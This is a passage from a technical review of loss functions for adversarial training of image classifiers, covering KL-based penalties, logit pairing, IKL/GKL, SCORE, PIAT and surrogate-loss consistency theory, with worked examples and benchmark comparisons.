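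The reversal may have a simpler explanation. The larger the gap between an image's top two scores, the more movement it can absorb before its prediction flips. Failures would then show smaller movements because their gaps were small, whether or not the network had trained on them too much. The experiment also doesn't vary the weights, so it can't show what extra emphasis does. The objection applies most strongly to MART, whose penalty pushes the clean and attacked predictions together on images where, by this measure, they may already be close. GAIRAT and MAIL instead weight cross-entropy, which rewards the right answer and not just agreement between the two predictions.

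*A3T* (2022) gives a different reason to reduce the influence of misclassified examples. It attributes the misclassification to nearby examples of other classes, which prevent the network from fitting the image. According to A3T, MART fills the neighbourhood with more samples of both the true class and the wrongly predicted one. A3T instead generates lower-loss samples for these images to distort the decision boundary less.

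An earlier method, max-margin adversarial training (MMA), goes further and trains on misclassified images without attacking them. In the experiment that motivated MART, leaving those images unattacked greatly reduced robustness. MMA does score poorly, and Wang and Liu list it at 43.1% under AutoAttack on WideResNet-34-10. However, MMA also varies the attack budget from image to image, so its treatment of misclassified images may not be the cause.

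Emphasizing hard examples doesn't always lead to a collapse like GAIRAT's. In the same list, EWAT, which weights each attacked image by how uncertain the prediction is, reaches 51.6%. SOVR, which switches some hard images to a loss that enlarges their score margins, reaches 53.1%. Neither is clearly better than standard AT with weight averaging, which reaches 52.7%, especially as the figures come from several papers.

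Wang and Liu's own method doesn't take difficulty into account. They add a penalty that makes the scores change evenly along the line from the clean image to the attacked one, so that the image halfway between them gets scores halfway between theirs. On ResNet-18, this raised standard AT's accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.7% to 48.0% and slightly improved its clean accuracy. Adding the penalty to MART raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 0.3 points but lowered clean accuracy by 2.5 points.

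## The case for redesigning the penalty between clean and attacked predictions

MART and ARoW keep the KL divergence from TRADES but weight it differently for each image. Other losses still encourage a network to respond similarly to clean and attacked images, but replace the KL divergence. Their designers object that part of its gradient can disappear, that it relies on predictions that may be wrong, or that it requires a closer match than robustness needs.

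### Adversarial logit pairing

The idea of penalising disagreement is slightly older than TRADES. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, trained on both clean and attacked images and added a penalty on the distance between the two sets of scores. In outline, the loss of adversarial logit pairing (ALP) is

$$\ell(f_\theta(x),y) + \ell(f_\theta(x+\delta),y) + \lambda\,\|f_\theta(x)-f_\theta(x+\delta)\|_2^2$$

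On ImageNet, a dataset of photographs in 1,000 classes, Kannan and colleagues reported 27.9% accuracy under PGD, up from 1.5% for the previous best defence. They also tried clean logit pairing, which pulls together the scores of pairs of clean images and uses no attacks in training. Its robustness was competitive with adversarial training on two datasets.

Neither result held up to attacks published later that year. In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) reduced an ALP network's accuracy to 0.6% under the threat model that Kannan and colleagues had specified, in which the attacker knows the weights and aims for a chosen wrong class. *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (2018) concluded that ALP may add some robustness, but far less than its designers claimed. Clean logit pairing and logit squeezing,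 a related penalty on the size of the scores, only made it harder for gradient attacks to find the perturbations that fool the network.

A weakness of the squared distance between scores is that a network can reduce it by shrinking all its scores. In the three-class example, the clean probabilities are (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and the attacked ones are (0.4, 0.5, 0.1). If each set of scores sums to zero, the squared distance between them is 1.11. Halving every score reduces it to 0.28 without changing either predicted class. *Improved Adversarial Robustness via Logit Regularization Methods* (2019) therefore treats ALP as partly a penalty on the size of the scores. It adds that the cross-entropy terms are typically about ten times larger than the pairing term.

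ALP's failure doesn't show that comparing predictions is a bad idea. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, notes that ALP also differs from standard AT in using training attacks that aim for a chosen wrong class, which changes the inner maximisation. TRADES compares predictions too, but its attack directly maximises the disagreement between them, and its robustness largely held up under AutoAttack.

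### Splitting the KL divergence into two losses

Cui, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss*, worked out how the KL divergence moves each of the two predictions. Let z be the scores on the clean image and p their probabilities, and let z′ and q be the same for the attacked image. The slopes of KL(p‖q) are

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{KL}}{\partial z'_j} = q_j - p_j, \qquad \frac{\partial\,\mathrm{KL}}{\partial z_j} = \sum_k p_j p_k\big[(z_j-z_k)-(z'_j-z'_k)\big]$$

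The penalty's gradient with respect to the attacked prediction equals that of a cross-entropy whose target is p instead of the true label. Such a target is called a soft label because it spreads its probability over several classes.

The slope on the clean side is computed over pairs of classes. For each pair, the square bracket measures how much the attack changed the gap between the two scores, and the product of the two clean probabilities weights that change. A weighted squared error on score gaps has the same slope.

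Adding the two losses gives the decoupled KL loss. Writing sg[·] for "stop gradient", which means that training treats the quantity inside as a constant, it is

$$\frac{\alpha}{4}\sum_{j,k}\mathrm{sg}[p_jp_k]\,\Big(z_j-z_k-\mathrm{sg}[z'_j-z'_k]\Big)^2 \;-\; \beta\sum_j \mathrm{sg}[p_j]\log q_j$$

With α = β = 1, its gradients equal those of the KL divergence. The factor of one quarter cancels two factors of two, one from counting each pair twice in the sum and one from differentiating the square.

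In the running example, the gap between the first two classes is 1.25 on the clean image and −0.22 on the attacked one, a change of 1.48. This change has weight 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14, so it adds 0.207 to the slope for the true class's clean score. The gap between the first and third classes adds another 0.039. The total is 0.246, which matches the slope that lowered clean confidence under TRADES in the first section. For the attacked image, the slope for the true class is 0.4 − 0.7 = −0.3.

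The decoupled loss and the KL divergence have the same gradients but different values, 1.18 and 0.2085 in this example. The difference doesn't affect training because training uses only the gradients.

The decomposition also shows what happens when one of the predictions can't move:

| Prediction held fixed | Squared error | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | moves the clean scores | moves the attacked scores |
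| Clean | no gradient | moves the attacked scores |
| Attacked | moves the clean scores | no gradient |

The first row covers the learner in TRADES, because one network makes both predictions and both can change. The second row covers knowledge distillation, which trains a small "student" network to match the probabilities of a larger, already trained "teacher". The teacher's prediction replaces the clean prediction and stays fixed, so the squared error has no effect on the student's training. The second row also covers the attacker in TRADES, since changing the perturbation doesn't affect the clean prediction.

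### Improved KL and Generalized KL

The Improved KL loss (IKL) makes two changes to the decoupled form. The first removes the stop gradient from the attacked score gaps, so the squared error moves both the clean and attacked predictions. Cui and colleagues call this breaking the asymmetry. In the example, with α = β = 1, the slope for the true class's attacked score changes from −0.3 to about −0.55. In distillation, the same change lets the squared error act on the student, which it doesn't do in the decoupled form.

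The other change is to the weights. In the KL divergence, the weight on each pair of classes comes from the network's prediction on a single image, which may be wrong. Suppose the first class is the true one but the network predicts (0.2, 0.7, 0.1). The pair of wrong classes then gets a weight of 0.07, while the pair of the true class and the third class gets 0.02.

IKL instead averages the predicted probabilities over all training images of the true class and multiplies those averages. If the averages were (0.6, 0.25, 0.15), the two weights would become about 0.04 and 0.09, so the gap involving the true class would count for more. The only overhead is a small table of class averages, but the penalty requires the true label, unlike the one in TRADES.

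Cui and colleagues attribute the benefit to protection against misleading predictions on hard images, but the averages also strengthen the penalty on easy ones. For an image with the prediction (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), the most heavily weighted pair of classes has a weight of 0.0098, so the squared error almost disappears. With the averages above, the same pair would have a weight of 0.15. Some of the benefit could come from this steadier penalty on images the network already classifies confidently.

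*Generalized Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss* (Cui, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Generalized KL loss (GKL), which adds a smoother weight function. It raises the weights to a power γ between 0 and 1, which brings them closer together. Weights of 0.14 and 0.02 differ by a factor of 7, but only by a factor of 1.8 when γ = 0.3. At γ = 0, all pairs count equally. The weights can still come from single images or from class averages.

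The motivation for smoothing comes from distillation. A teacher is often much more confident about some classes than others, and the student matches the very confident predictions poorly. The usual fix is to divide the scores by a temperature before computing probabilities. A high temperature flattens the teacher's predictions, but it also erases information about which classes resemble each other. GKL flattens only the weights and leaves the soft labels unchanged.

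### Which changes help

Cui and colleagues tested the changes one at a time, on CIFAR-100 for adversarial training and on ImageNet for distillation. The figures are accuracies in per cent:

| Loss | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack | ImageNet student |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL | 62.87 | 30.29 | 71.03 |
| Decoupled KL | 62.54 | 30.20 | 71.03 |
| With broken asymmetry | 62.69 | 30.42 | 71.60 |
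| With smoother weights from single images | 62.69 | 30.42 | 71.80 |
| With class-wise weights | 65.76 | 31.91 | 71.91 |

These figures come from the 2025 paper. The 2023 paper has no row for smoother weights and lists 71.80 for broken asymmetry alone, so the split between those two steps in distillation is uncertain.

Breaking the asymmetry helps mainly in distillation, as expected from the gradients. There it raises the student's accuracy by 0.6 to 0.8 points by restoring a missing term. In adversarial training that term was already active, and robust accuracy rises by 0.2 points. This gain could easily be noise, since KL and decoupled KL differ by 0.1 points even though their gradients are identical.

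Class-wise weights matter mainly for adversarial training. They account for 1.5 of the 1.6 points that IKL gains over KL under AutoAttack, but they add at most 0.3 points to distillation.

GKL's smoother weights did not improve adversarial training in this test, with accuracies identical to two decimals with and without them. They do help distillation on an ImageNet variant in which some classes have few images. The student's accuracy was 44.3% with KL, 44.6% with class-wise weights and no smoothing, and 45.4% with γ = 0.3. Tuning the temperature of ordinary KL distillation gave 44.5% at best.

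Cui and colleagues also flatten the class-wise averages by computing them at a temperature of 4. At a temperature of 1, robust accuracy was 31.35%, a point above the KL baseline, but clean accuracy was 59.99%, nearly three points below it. Raising the temperature to 4 added almost six points of clean accuracy and about half a point of robust accuracy. Most of the robustness gain therefore seems to come from the averaging, and the gain in clean accuracy from the flattening.

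Splitting the loss also lets its two parts have different strengths. KL corresponds to α = β, but the reported IKL setting is α/4 = 5 and β = 5, so α is four times β. This may partly compensate for the flatter weights. It also means that the last row of the table differs from KL in the ratio of α to β as well as in where the weights come from.

The advantage holds across a range of settings. When Cui and colleagues varied α/4 from 3 to 6 and β from 2 to 5, robust accuracy stayed between 30.95% and 31.91%, always above the KL baseline. With α/4 = 3, IKL reached 31.3% robust accuracy and 67.5% clean accuracy.

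The main comparisons list IKL's clean accuracy as 65.76%, but two other tables in the 2023 paper list it as 63.40%, with the same AutoAttack figure of 31.91%. If the lower number is right, IKL improves clean accuracy over KL by about half a point rather than three.

### AutoAttack results and training recipes

The headline comparisons use WideResNets (WRN), with and without extra images from a generative model. Each pair below gives clean accuracy and then accuracy under AutoAttack:

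| Dataset and network | Extra data or augmentation | Comparison method | IKL |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WRN-34-10 | none | AWP: 85.36 / 56.17 | 84.80 / 57.09 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-34-10 | AutoAugment | ACAT: 88.64 / 57.05 | 85.20 / 57.62 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | 20 million generated images | DM-AT: 92.44 / 67.31 | 92.16 / 67.75 |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-34-10 | none | LAS-AT: 64.89 / 30.77 | 65.76 / 31.91 |
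| CIFAR-100, WRN-34-10 | AutoAugment | ACAT: 68.74 / 31.30 | 66.08 / 32.53 |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-28-10 | 50 million generated images | DM-AT: 72.58 / 38.83 | 73.85 / 39.18 |

AutoAugment is a set of learned image transformations. The methods in the third column are earlier forms of adversarial training. GKL's results are the same as IKL's except in the last row, where GKL has 39.37% robust accuracy and 73.65% clean accuracy.

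Only some of these comparisons test the loss by itself. For the models trained without generated images, Cui and colleagues started from an improved version of TRADES. It increases the attack budget during training and uses adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which also trains the network at the worst nearby weights. The KL baseline in their ablation has both features, so neither can explain the 1.6-point gain on CIFAR-100.

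The published methods in the first, second, fourth and fifth rows used different training recipes. On CIFAR-100 without extra data, the AWP entry scored 28.86% under AutoAttack, three points below IKL. But Cui and colleagues' own KL baseline scored 30.29%, so nearly half of IKL's lead came from the recipe. They list no such baseline for CIFAR-10 without extra data, so we can't tell how much of IKL's 0.9-point lead over AWP there came from the loss.

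The comparisons with generated images are better controlled because Cui and colleagues followed the training configuration of DM-AT, which adds images from a diffusion model to the training set, and changed only the loss. IKL gained 0.44 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.35 on CIFAR-100, much less than the 1.6 points it gained without generated images. The gains may be smaller because millions of extra images reduce the influence of an unreliable prediction for any one image, although the network and training recipe also differ.

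IKL's robustness doesn't look like gradient masking. On CIFAR-100, IKL beat KL by 0.7 points under PGD-20 and by 1.6 under AutoAttack, the stronger attack. The advantages of GAIRAT and MART shrank or disappeared under AutoAttack. IKL also beat KL at attack budgets other than the 8/255 used in training, by 1.4 points at 2/255 and 0.8 points at 12/255.

In *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, Wang (2026) re-attacked models from the IKL paper with a different set of attacks and measured robust accuracies of 67.7% on CIFAR-10 and 38.6% on CIFAR-100, similar to the IKL paper's own figures. This supports the models' robustness but not the small gain over DM-AT, because Wang didn't test a matching network trained with KL.

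### SCORE and squared distance

Pang and colleagues (2022) object to KL for a different reason. They point out that a perturbed image could have slightly different true class probabilities from the original, but standard robust training pushes the model toward the same prediction everywhere in the box. Their method, SCORE, would instead compare the prediction on the attacked image with that image's true probabilities.

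Those true probabilities are unknown, but a distance that obeys the triangle inequality gets around the problem. Let π(x) be the true class probabilities at x, p(x) the network's prediction, and D the distance. Then

$$D\big(\pi(x'),\,p(x')\big) \;\le\; D\big(\pi(x'),\,\pi(x)\big) + D\big(\pi(x),\,p(x')\big)$$

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the network, so reducing the second during training lowers an upper bound on the error that SCORE targets. This bound relies on the triangle inequality, which KL doesn't obey, so Pang and colleagues replace KL with distance-based penalties such as the squared error between predicted probabilities.

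The argument supports using a distance, but not squared error in particular, since any other distance would also satisfy the inequality. It is also unclear how much the argument matters in practice for the usual CIFAR-10 perturbation budget. If a change is too small for a person to notice, the true class probabilities should hardly move, so the new target is almost the same as the old one.

SCORE can replace the KL penalty in TRADES without changing the rest of the method, so training both with the same recipe would test the penalty directly. Comparing SCORE's leaderboard models with the original TRADES model doesn't isolate the penalty's effect, because the SCORE models were also trained on generated images.

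### PIAT and normalised scores

He, Liu and colleagues (2023) argue in *PIAT* that the KL penalty is too strict. In their view, attacked images follow a different distribution from clean ones, so the two predictions should be roughly similar but needn't match. They add that converting scores to probabilities inflates the largest one and shrinks the others, so training with KL neglects useful information in the smaller scores.

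Their penalty, the normalised mean squared error (NMSE), divides each vector of scores by its length before comparing them:

$$(1-p_y(x))\,\left\|\frac{f_\theta(x)}{\|f_\theta(x)\|_2}-\frac{f_\theta(x+\delta)}{\|f_\theta(x+\delta)\|_2}\right\|_2^2$$

Multiplying all the scores by a positive constant leaves this penalty's distance unchanged, so training can't lower the penalty just by shrinking the scores, as it can with ALP. The penalty is weighted as in MART, and the classification term is cross-entropy on the attacked image, as in standard AT.

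The running example shows how the three penalties differ. The clean prediction is again (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the scores of each prediction sum to zero, and the NMSE column leaves out the weight, which is 0.3 in every row:

| Attacked prediction | Correct? | KL | Squared distance between probabilities | NMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 0.5, 0.1) | no | 0.209 | 0.180 | 0.630 |
| (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) | yes | 0.201 | 0.140 | 0.128 |
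| (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) | yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) | yes | 0.171 | 0.065 | 0.128 |

Squared distance separates the misclassification from the correct predictions more clearly than KL does, and it penalises the attacked prediction much less for becoming more confident in the right answer. NMSE penalises the misclassification about five times as heavily as either correct prediction. It also gives the second and fourth rows the same value, because their scores point in the same direction and differ only in size, so confidence on attacked images has to come from the cross-entropy term.

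Adding the same constant to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged but changes the direction of the score vector, so the NMSE penalty can respond to a shift that has no effect on the prediction.

PIAT combines NMSE with a change to the training procedure. At the end of each epoch, it replaces the network's weights with a mixture of the new weights and those from the previous epoch, and training continues from there. The share of the old weights grows over time. Mixing the weights smooths training and reduces robust overfitting whatever loss is used, so any test of NMSE has to separate its effect from that of the mixing.

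He and colleagues tested NMSE with and without the mixing on ResNet-18. Without mixing, adding NMSE to standard AT raised AutoAttack accuracy from 46.33% to 46.60% on CIFAR-10 and from 23.85% to 24.82% on CIFAR-100. (Their text reports gains of 0.37 and 1.62 points, which are larger than these figures give.) With mixing, adding NMSE raised AutoAttack accuracy by about 1.6 points on both datasets, but clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 dropped from 58.8% to 54.3%.

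These tests show that NMSE improves on having no penalty, which is a different claim from improving on KL. The closest comparison with KL uses the larger WRN-32-10 and mixes the weights in both cases:

| Dataset | Loss | Clean | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES | 82.08 | 58.93 | 53.73 |
| CIFAR-10 | NMSE | 85.04 | 58.04 | 53.83 |
| CIFAR-100 | TRADES | 59.78 | 34.52 | 29.25 |
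| CIFAR-100 | NMSE | 61.04 | 35.15 | 30.07 |

The two losses are almost tied under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, and NMSE leads by 0.8 points on CIFAR-100. NMSE also has higher clean accuracy on both datasets. But the losses also differ in how they measure disagreement, how they weight each image, and whether the cross-entropy uses the clean or the attacked image. So the higher clean accuracy could come from the weighting, which reduces the pressure on clean confidence as it does in MART.

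Without mixing, NMSE is not clearly more robust than TRADES. On ResNet-18, standard AT with NMSE scored 46.6% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, against 48.0% for TRADES, and the two were within 0.1 points of each other on CIFAR-100. Clean accuracy was again higher with NMSE, by 2.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.9 on CIFAR-100.

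## The case for losses with a consistency guarantee

The penalties in the previous section rest on arguments about gradients and on experiments. Other researchers argue that a surrogate loss should come with a proof that minimising it also minimises robust error. Most losses in use, including the cross-entropy of standard AT, have no such proof.

Cross-entropy is an upper bound on the error, but lowering it doesn't always lower the error. Suppose there are two classes and ten attacked images. Network A gives the true class a probability of 0.45 on all ten, so its average cross-entropy is 0.80 and every prediction is wrong. Network B gives the true class 0.99 on nine images and 0.0001 on the tenth, so its average is 0.93 and only one prediction is wrong. A learner that minimizes cross-entropy would pick network A. Robey and colleagues objected to the attacker's use of cross-entropy, but this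 problem affects the learner and would remain even if the attack always found the worst perturbation.

### Calibration and consistency

Consistency allows reversals like this one while the loss is still high, but rules them out as the loss approaches its minimum. Most of the theory covers two classes, labelled +1 and −1, with a single score f(x) whose sign is the prediction. The loss φ(yf(x)) decreases as the margin yf(x) grows. Write R̃_φ for the average worst-case loss and R_rob for the robust error, with stars for their lowest achievable values. The loss is consistent if, for every data distribution and every sequence of classifiers f₁, f₂, …,

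$$\tilde R_\phi(f_n) \to \tilde R_\phi^* \quad\Longrightarrow\quad R_{\mathrm{rob}}(f_n) \to R_{\mathrm{rob}}^*$$

If the classifiers must come from a restricted set H, such as linear models, the starred terms are the best values within H, and the property is called H-consistency.

Checking every distribution is difficult, so researchers usually start with calibration, which considers one input at a time. Let η be the probability that input x has the label +1. Without an attack, a score of α at x has the expected loss

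$$C_\phi(\eta,\alpha) = \eta\,\phi(\alpha) + (1-\eta)\,\phi(-\alpha)$$

A loss is calibrated if, for every x, every η and every tolerance t > 0, there is some s > 0 such that any classifier whose expected loss at x is within s of the minimum also has an expected error at x within t of the minimum.

Without an attack, calibration and consistency are equivalent for continuous losses and unrestricted classifiers. An unrestricted classifier's score can be set separately at each input, so minimizing the expected loss at every input also minimizes it overall. By a classical theorem, a convex loss φ is consistent if and only if it has a negative derivative at zero. The logistic loss, which is cross-entropy for two classes, meets this condition.

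An attack breaks the equivalence because the worst-case loss at x depends on the scores all around x, and the regions around nearby inputs overlap. Take two equally likely inputs that are 1.5ε apart, one always labelled +1 and the other always −1. A classifier that gives the same answer everywhere has no robust error at the input with that label, so the lowest robust error at each input is zero. But the attacker can move either input to the midpoint between them, where a classifier can give only one answer, so the overall robust error is at least ½. This difference between the best overall value and the average of the best values at each input is the minimizability gap.

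*Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification* (Meunier, Ettedgui et al., 2022) concludes that calibration is still necessary for consistency under attack but may no longer be sufficient. Bao, Scott and Sugiyama (2020) originally stated in *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification* that calibration implies consistency, but withdrew the claim in a corrigendum after other researchers found a counterexample. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) repeats the corrected conclusion for restricted sets of classifiers.

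### Why convex losses fail for linear classifiers

Bao and colleagues study linear classifiers f(x) = w·x, where w has length 1. The attacker may add any perturbation of Euclidean length at most ε, which changes the score by at most ε. The attack therefore succeeds whenever the margin yf(x) is ε or less. When the score is between −ε and ε, the attacker can push the prediction to either side.

Now suppose an input is equally likely to have either label. If its score lies outside the band, the attacker can't change the prediction, which is right for one label and wrong for the other, so the expected error is ½. If the score lies inside the band, the attacker, who knows the label, can always push it to the wrong side, so the error is 1.

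A convex loss favours the inside of the band, or at best has no preference. By convexity,

$$\tfrac12\phi(\alpha) + \tfrac12\phi(-\alpha) \;\ge\; \phi(0)$$

so a score of zero, in the middle of the band, always gives the lowest expected loss. The table shows this for the logistic loss with ε = 0.5, next to a non-convex loss discussed below:

| Score | Robust error | Expected logistic loss | Expected shifted sigmoid loss |
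|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.693 | 0.731 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.701 | 0.728 |
| 0.75 | ½ | 0.762 | 0.707 |
| 1 | ½ | 0.813 | 0.690 |

Training on attacked inputs doesn't solve the problem. For a linear classifier, the worst perturbation subtracts ε from the margin, so the loss becomes φ(yf(x) − ε), which is still convex. In this example, the worst-case logistic loss is lower at a score of zero (0.974) than at 0.75 (1.039). Bao and colleagues prove that no convex loss is calibrated for robust error with these linear classifiers.

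### Shifted sigmoid and ramp losses

The shifted sigmoid loss is

$$\phi(\alpha) = \frac{1}{1+e^{\alpha-\tau}}$$

The loss falls from 1 to 0 as the margin grows, and the shift τ moves the fall towards larger margins. The table uses τ = 1. At a score of zero, the loss is 0.731 for both labels. At a very large score, it is almost 0 for one label and almost 1 for the other, so the average approaches ½. A score that strongly favours one label therefore has a lower average loss than a score near zero. Without the shift, the losses for the two labels add up to 1 at every score, so the average is the same inside and outside the band.

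The ramp loss replaces the sigmoid's S-shaped curve with a straight slope between two flat parts. Bao and colleagues' version is min{1, max{0, (1 − α + τ)/2}}. It is calibrated for linear classifiers when the shift τ is between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, while the sigmoid is calibrated for any positive shift.

These losses are harder to train with because they flatten out for badly misclassified inputs. At a margin of −5, the slope is −0.993 for the logistic loss and −0.0025 for the shifted sigmoid, so with the shifted sigmoid the worst mistakes contribute almost nothing to the gradient.

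Bao and colleagues tested linear classifiers that separate 0 from each of the other nine MNIST digits, with ε = 0.1. The logistic loss gave robust errors between 26% and 32%, and the ramp loss between 3% and 23%. But the hinge loss, which is convex and therefore not calibrated, beat the sigmoid on seven of the nine pairs and matched or beat the ramp on three. The ramp loss also had a shift of 0.5, outside the range of 0.9 to 1.1 that calibration requires at this ε, so calibration doesn't explain its good results.

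### When convex losses work

The counterexample needs an input whose two labels are equally likely. Bao and colleagues show that convex losses can be calibrated if every input's label is sufficiently certain, meaning |2η − 1| ≥ ξ (Massart's noise condition). The hinge loss is then calibrated for any positive ξ. The logistic loss needs ξ > tanh(ε/2), because it is minimized at a score of ln(η/(1 − η)), which must lie outside the band. The more likely label must therefore have a probability above 0.622 at every input when ε = 0.5, and above 0.525 when ε = 0.1.

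Meunier and colleagues prove that if some classifier has zero robust error, every loss that is calibrated without an attack, including the logistic loss, is also consistent under attack. This condition can hold when the attacker can reach only inputs with the same label. The proof assumes that the learner can choose any classifier.

Restricting the classifiers to linear ones changes the answer. In *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses*, Awasthi, Frank and colleagues (2021) constructed a dataset in which each class lies on a line segment slightly more than ε = 0.1 from a vertical boundary, so that boundary has no robust error. Training with the logistic and hinge losses gave robust errors of 7.6% and 7.0%, and a calibrated ramp and a calibrated sigmoid both gave 7.8%. Only a ramp loss that reached zero at the margins available in this dataset gave a boundary with no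 robust error. The other losses kept decreasing as margins grew, so minimizing them tilted the boundary, which increased the margin on some inputs and reduced it on others.

Awasthi, Frank and colleagues therefore add two conditions to their positive results. The set of classifiers must contain one with zero robust error and one that at least approximately reaches the lowest surrogate loss of any classifier. Under these conditions, they prove that suitable ramp losses are consistent for several sets of classifiers, including networks with one hidden layer.

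No continuous loss, convex or not, is consistent for linear classifiers without assumptions about the data. The proof flips labels at different rates in different parts of a disc, which leaves the best robust classifier unchanged but shifts the surrogate's minimiser towards a different one. In a similar experiment on a circle, the best robust error was 50.0%, but the hinge, logistic and ramp losses all gave 52.6%. Minimising any of these losses, or the sigmoid loss, gave a boundary about 37 degrees from the best one. The results were almost the same for the two calibrated losses as for the two uncalibrated ones.

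Awasthi, Frank and colleagues also extend the case against convex losses beyond linear models, to function classes such as networks with one hidden layer. They show that worst-case convex losses aren't calibrated for any class that contains the zero function and, for every input, one function that is positive on all allowed perturbations of that input and one that is negative on all of them.

### Consistency over all classifiers

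Some losses are consistent for every data distribution if the learner may choose any classifier. Meunier and colleagues identified the shifted sigmoid as a candidate. They proved that a loss isn't calibrated if its average over the two labels is lowest at a score of zero, and that for most ordinary losses, avoiding this is enough for calibration. They conjectured that shifted losses were also consistent, but couldn't prove it.

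Frank and Niles-Weed (2023), in *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification*, confirmed the conjecture. For continuous, non-negative, non-increasing losses that tend to zero as the margin grows, they proved that a loss is consistent exactly when

$$\inf_\alpha\; \tfrac12\big[\phi(\alpha)+\phi(-\alpha)\big] \;<\; \phi(0)$$

For the shifted sigmoid with τ = 1, the left side is 0.5 and the right side is 0.731. A convex loss fails the condition because the two sides are equal.

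Their counterexample for convex losses adapts one by Meunier and colleagues. Both labels are equally likely at every input, and the inputs lie in a ball so small that the attacker can move any input to any other. For each n, a classifier gives the centre of the ball a score of 1/n and every other point −1/n. The attacker can always reach a score with the wrong sign, so the robust error is 1 for every n. But the worst-case loss is φ(−1/n), which approaches φ(0), the lowest worst-case loss any classifier can achieve, as n grows. A classifier that always gives the same answer has a robust error of only ½.

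The classifiers in this example never give a score of exactly zero, so it also avoids a dispute about how to count such scores. Bao and colleagues, and Awasthi, Frank and colleagues, sometimes count a score of zero as wrong for both labels. Meunier and colleagues object that no convex loss would then be consistent even without an attack, because a constant score of zero minimises any convex loss when both labels are equally likely for every input. They assign zero to one of the classes instead, and convex losses still fail under that rule.

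In *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification*, Frank (2025) describes such failures as atypical. When the inputs have a probability density, a convex loss that is consistent without an attack stays consistent under attack if and only if the best robust classifier is essentially unique. Two best classifiers count as the same if every classifier between them is equally good. In the coin-toss example, always answering +1 and always answering −1 are both optimal, but mixtures of the two are worse, so the best classifier is not unique. Equivalently, the loss stays consistent if, and only if, under some optimal attack, almost no attacked inputs have equally likely labels. Frank also bounds how quickly robust error approaches its minimum as the surrogate risk approaches its own, including for convex losses on distributions where they are consistent.

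### From the theory to PSAL

In *Theoretically Grounded Loss Functions and Algorithms for Adversarial Robustness*, Awasthi, Mao and colleagues (2023) used this theory to design the principled smooth adversarial loss (PSAL) for deep networks.

The construction starts with two classes and a non-increasing φ whose slope is never steeper than μ. The worst-case loss is the clean loss plus whatever the attack adds. The attack can add at most μ times the drop in the margin, so for any ν ≥ μ,

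$$\max_\delta \phi\big(yf(x+\delta)\big) \;\le\; \phi\big(yf(x)\big) + \nu \max_\delta \big[yf(x) - yf(x+\delta)\big]$$

For more classes, let Δ(x) be the list of gaps between the true class's score and each of the other scores. The loss becomes

$$\sum_{k\neq y}\phi\big(\Delta_k(x)\big) + \nu \max_\delta \big\|\Delta(x+\delta)-\Delta(x)\big\|_2$$

The sum pushes the true class's score above every other class's score on the clean image, and the penalty limits how far the attack can change the gaps between them. TRADES has the same structure. The penalty also resembles the squared error that Cui and colleagues found inside the KL divergence, but it covers only the gaps that involve the true class and weights them equally.

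In their experiments, Awasthi, Mao and colleagues squared the norm. They used φ(t) = log₂(1 + e^(−t/ρ)) on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, and φ(t) = e^(−t/ρ) on CIFAR-100. The parameter ρ sets how large a gap has to be before the loss becomes small.

The three-class example, with a clean prediction of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), shows what the squared penalty measures. The theory covers networks with or without a final softmax, the step that turns scores into probabilities, so the table gives both versions with ν = 1:

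| Attacked prediction | Correct? | Penalty on raw scores | Penalty on probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 0.5, 0.1) | no | 2.49 | 0.45 |
| (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) | yes | 3.68 | 0.41 |
| (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) | yes | 0 | 0 |
| (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) | yes | 3.57 | 0.19 |

The penalty for the misclassification is smaller than for two of the correct predictions when computed on raw scores, but the largest, by a small margin, when computed on probabilities. The penalty measures how much the gaps change, not whether the change crosses a decision boundary. The theory gives no reason to prefer raw scores over probabilities, or the reverse.

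### What the PSAL guarantee covers

The main theorem concerns a related loss that PSAL doesn't minimise. Let ψ be a bounded function that equals 1 for negative gaps, falls to 0 as the gap grows to ρ, and stays there. Add up ψ over the wrong classes and take the worst case over the allowed perturbations. For the resulting average loss R̃_ψ, Awasthi, Mao and colleagues prove the H-consistency bound

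$$R_{\mathrm{rob}}(f) - R_{\mathrm{rob}}^* \;\le\; \tilde R_\psi(f) - \tilde R_\psi^* + M_\psi - M_{\mathrm{rob}}$$

where M_ψ and M_rob are the minimizability gaps of the two losses. The bound holds for any number of classes and for every classifier in the set, not only in the limit. If both gaps are zero, a network whose surrogate loss is within 0.05 of its minimum also has a robust error within 0.05 of the lowest achievable.

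The set of classifiers must treat all classes alike. For every input, it must also contain a classifier that ranks the classes in the same order under every allowed perturbation and keeps their scores at least ρ apart. Common neural networks meet these conditions for a suitable ρ. A small ρ makes the conditions easier to meet and brings ψ closer to the error, but makes the loss harder to optimise.

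PSAL minimises a larger, smoother loss than R̃_ψ(f). Its guarantee replaces R̃_ψ(f) with this loss but still subtracts R̃*_ψ, the minimum of R̃_ψ. The right-hand side could therefore be positive even for a network that minimised PSAL's loss perfectly, and that network's robust error could be above the lowest achievable. The step from ARoW's bound to its final loss has a similar weakness.

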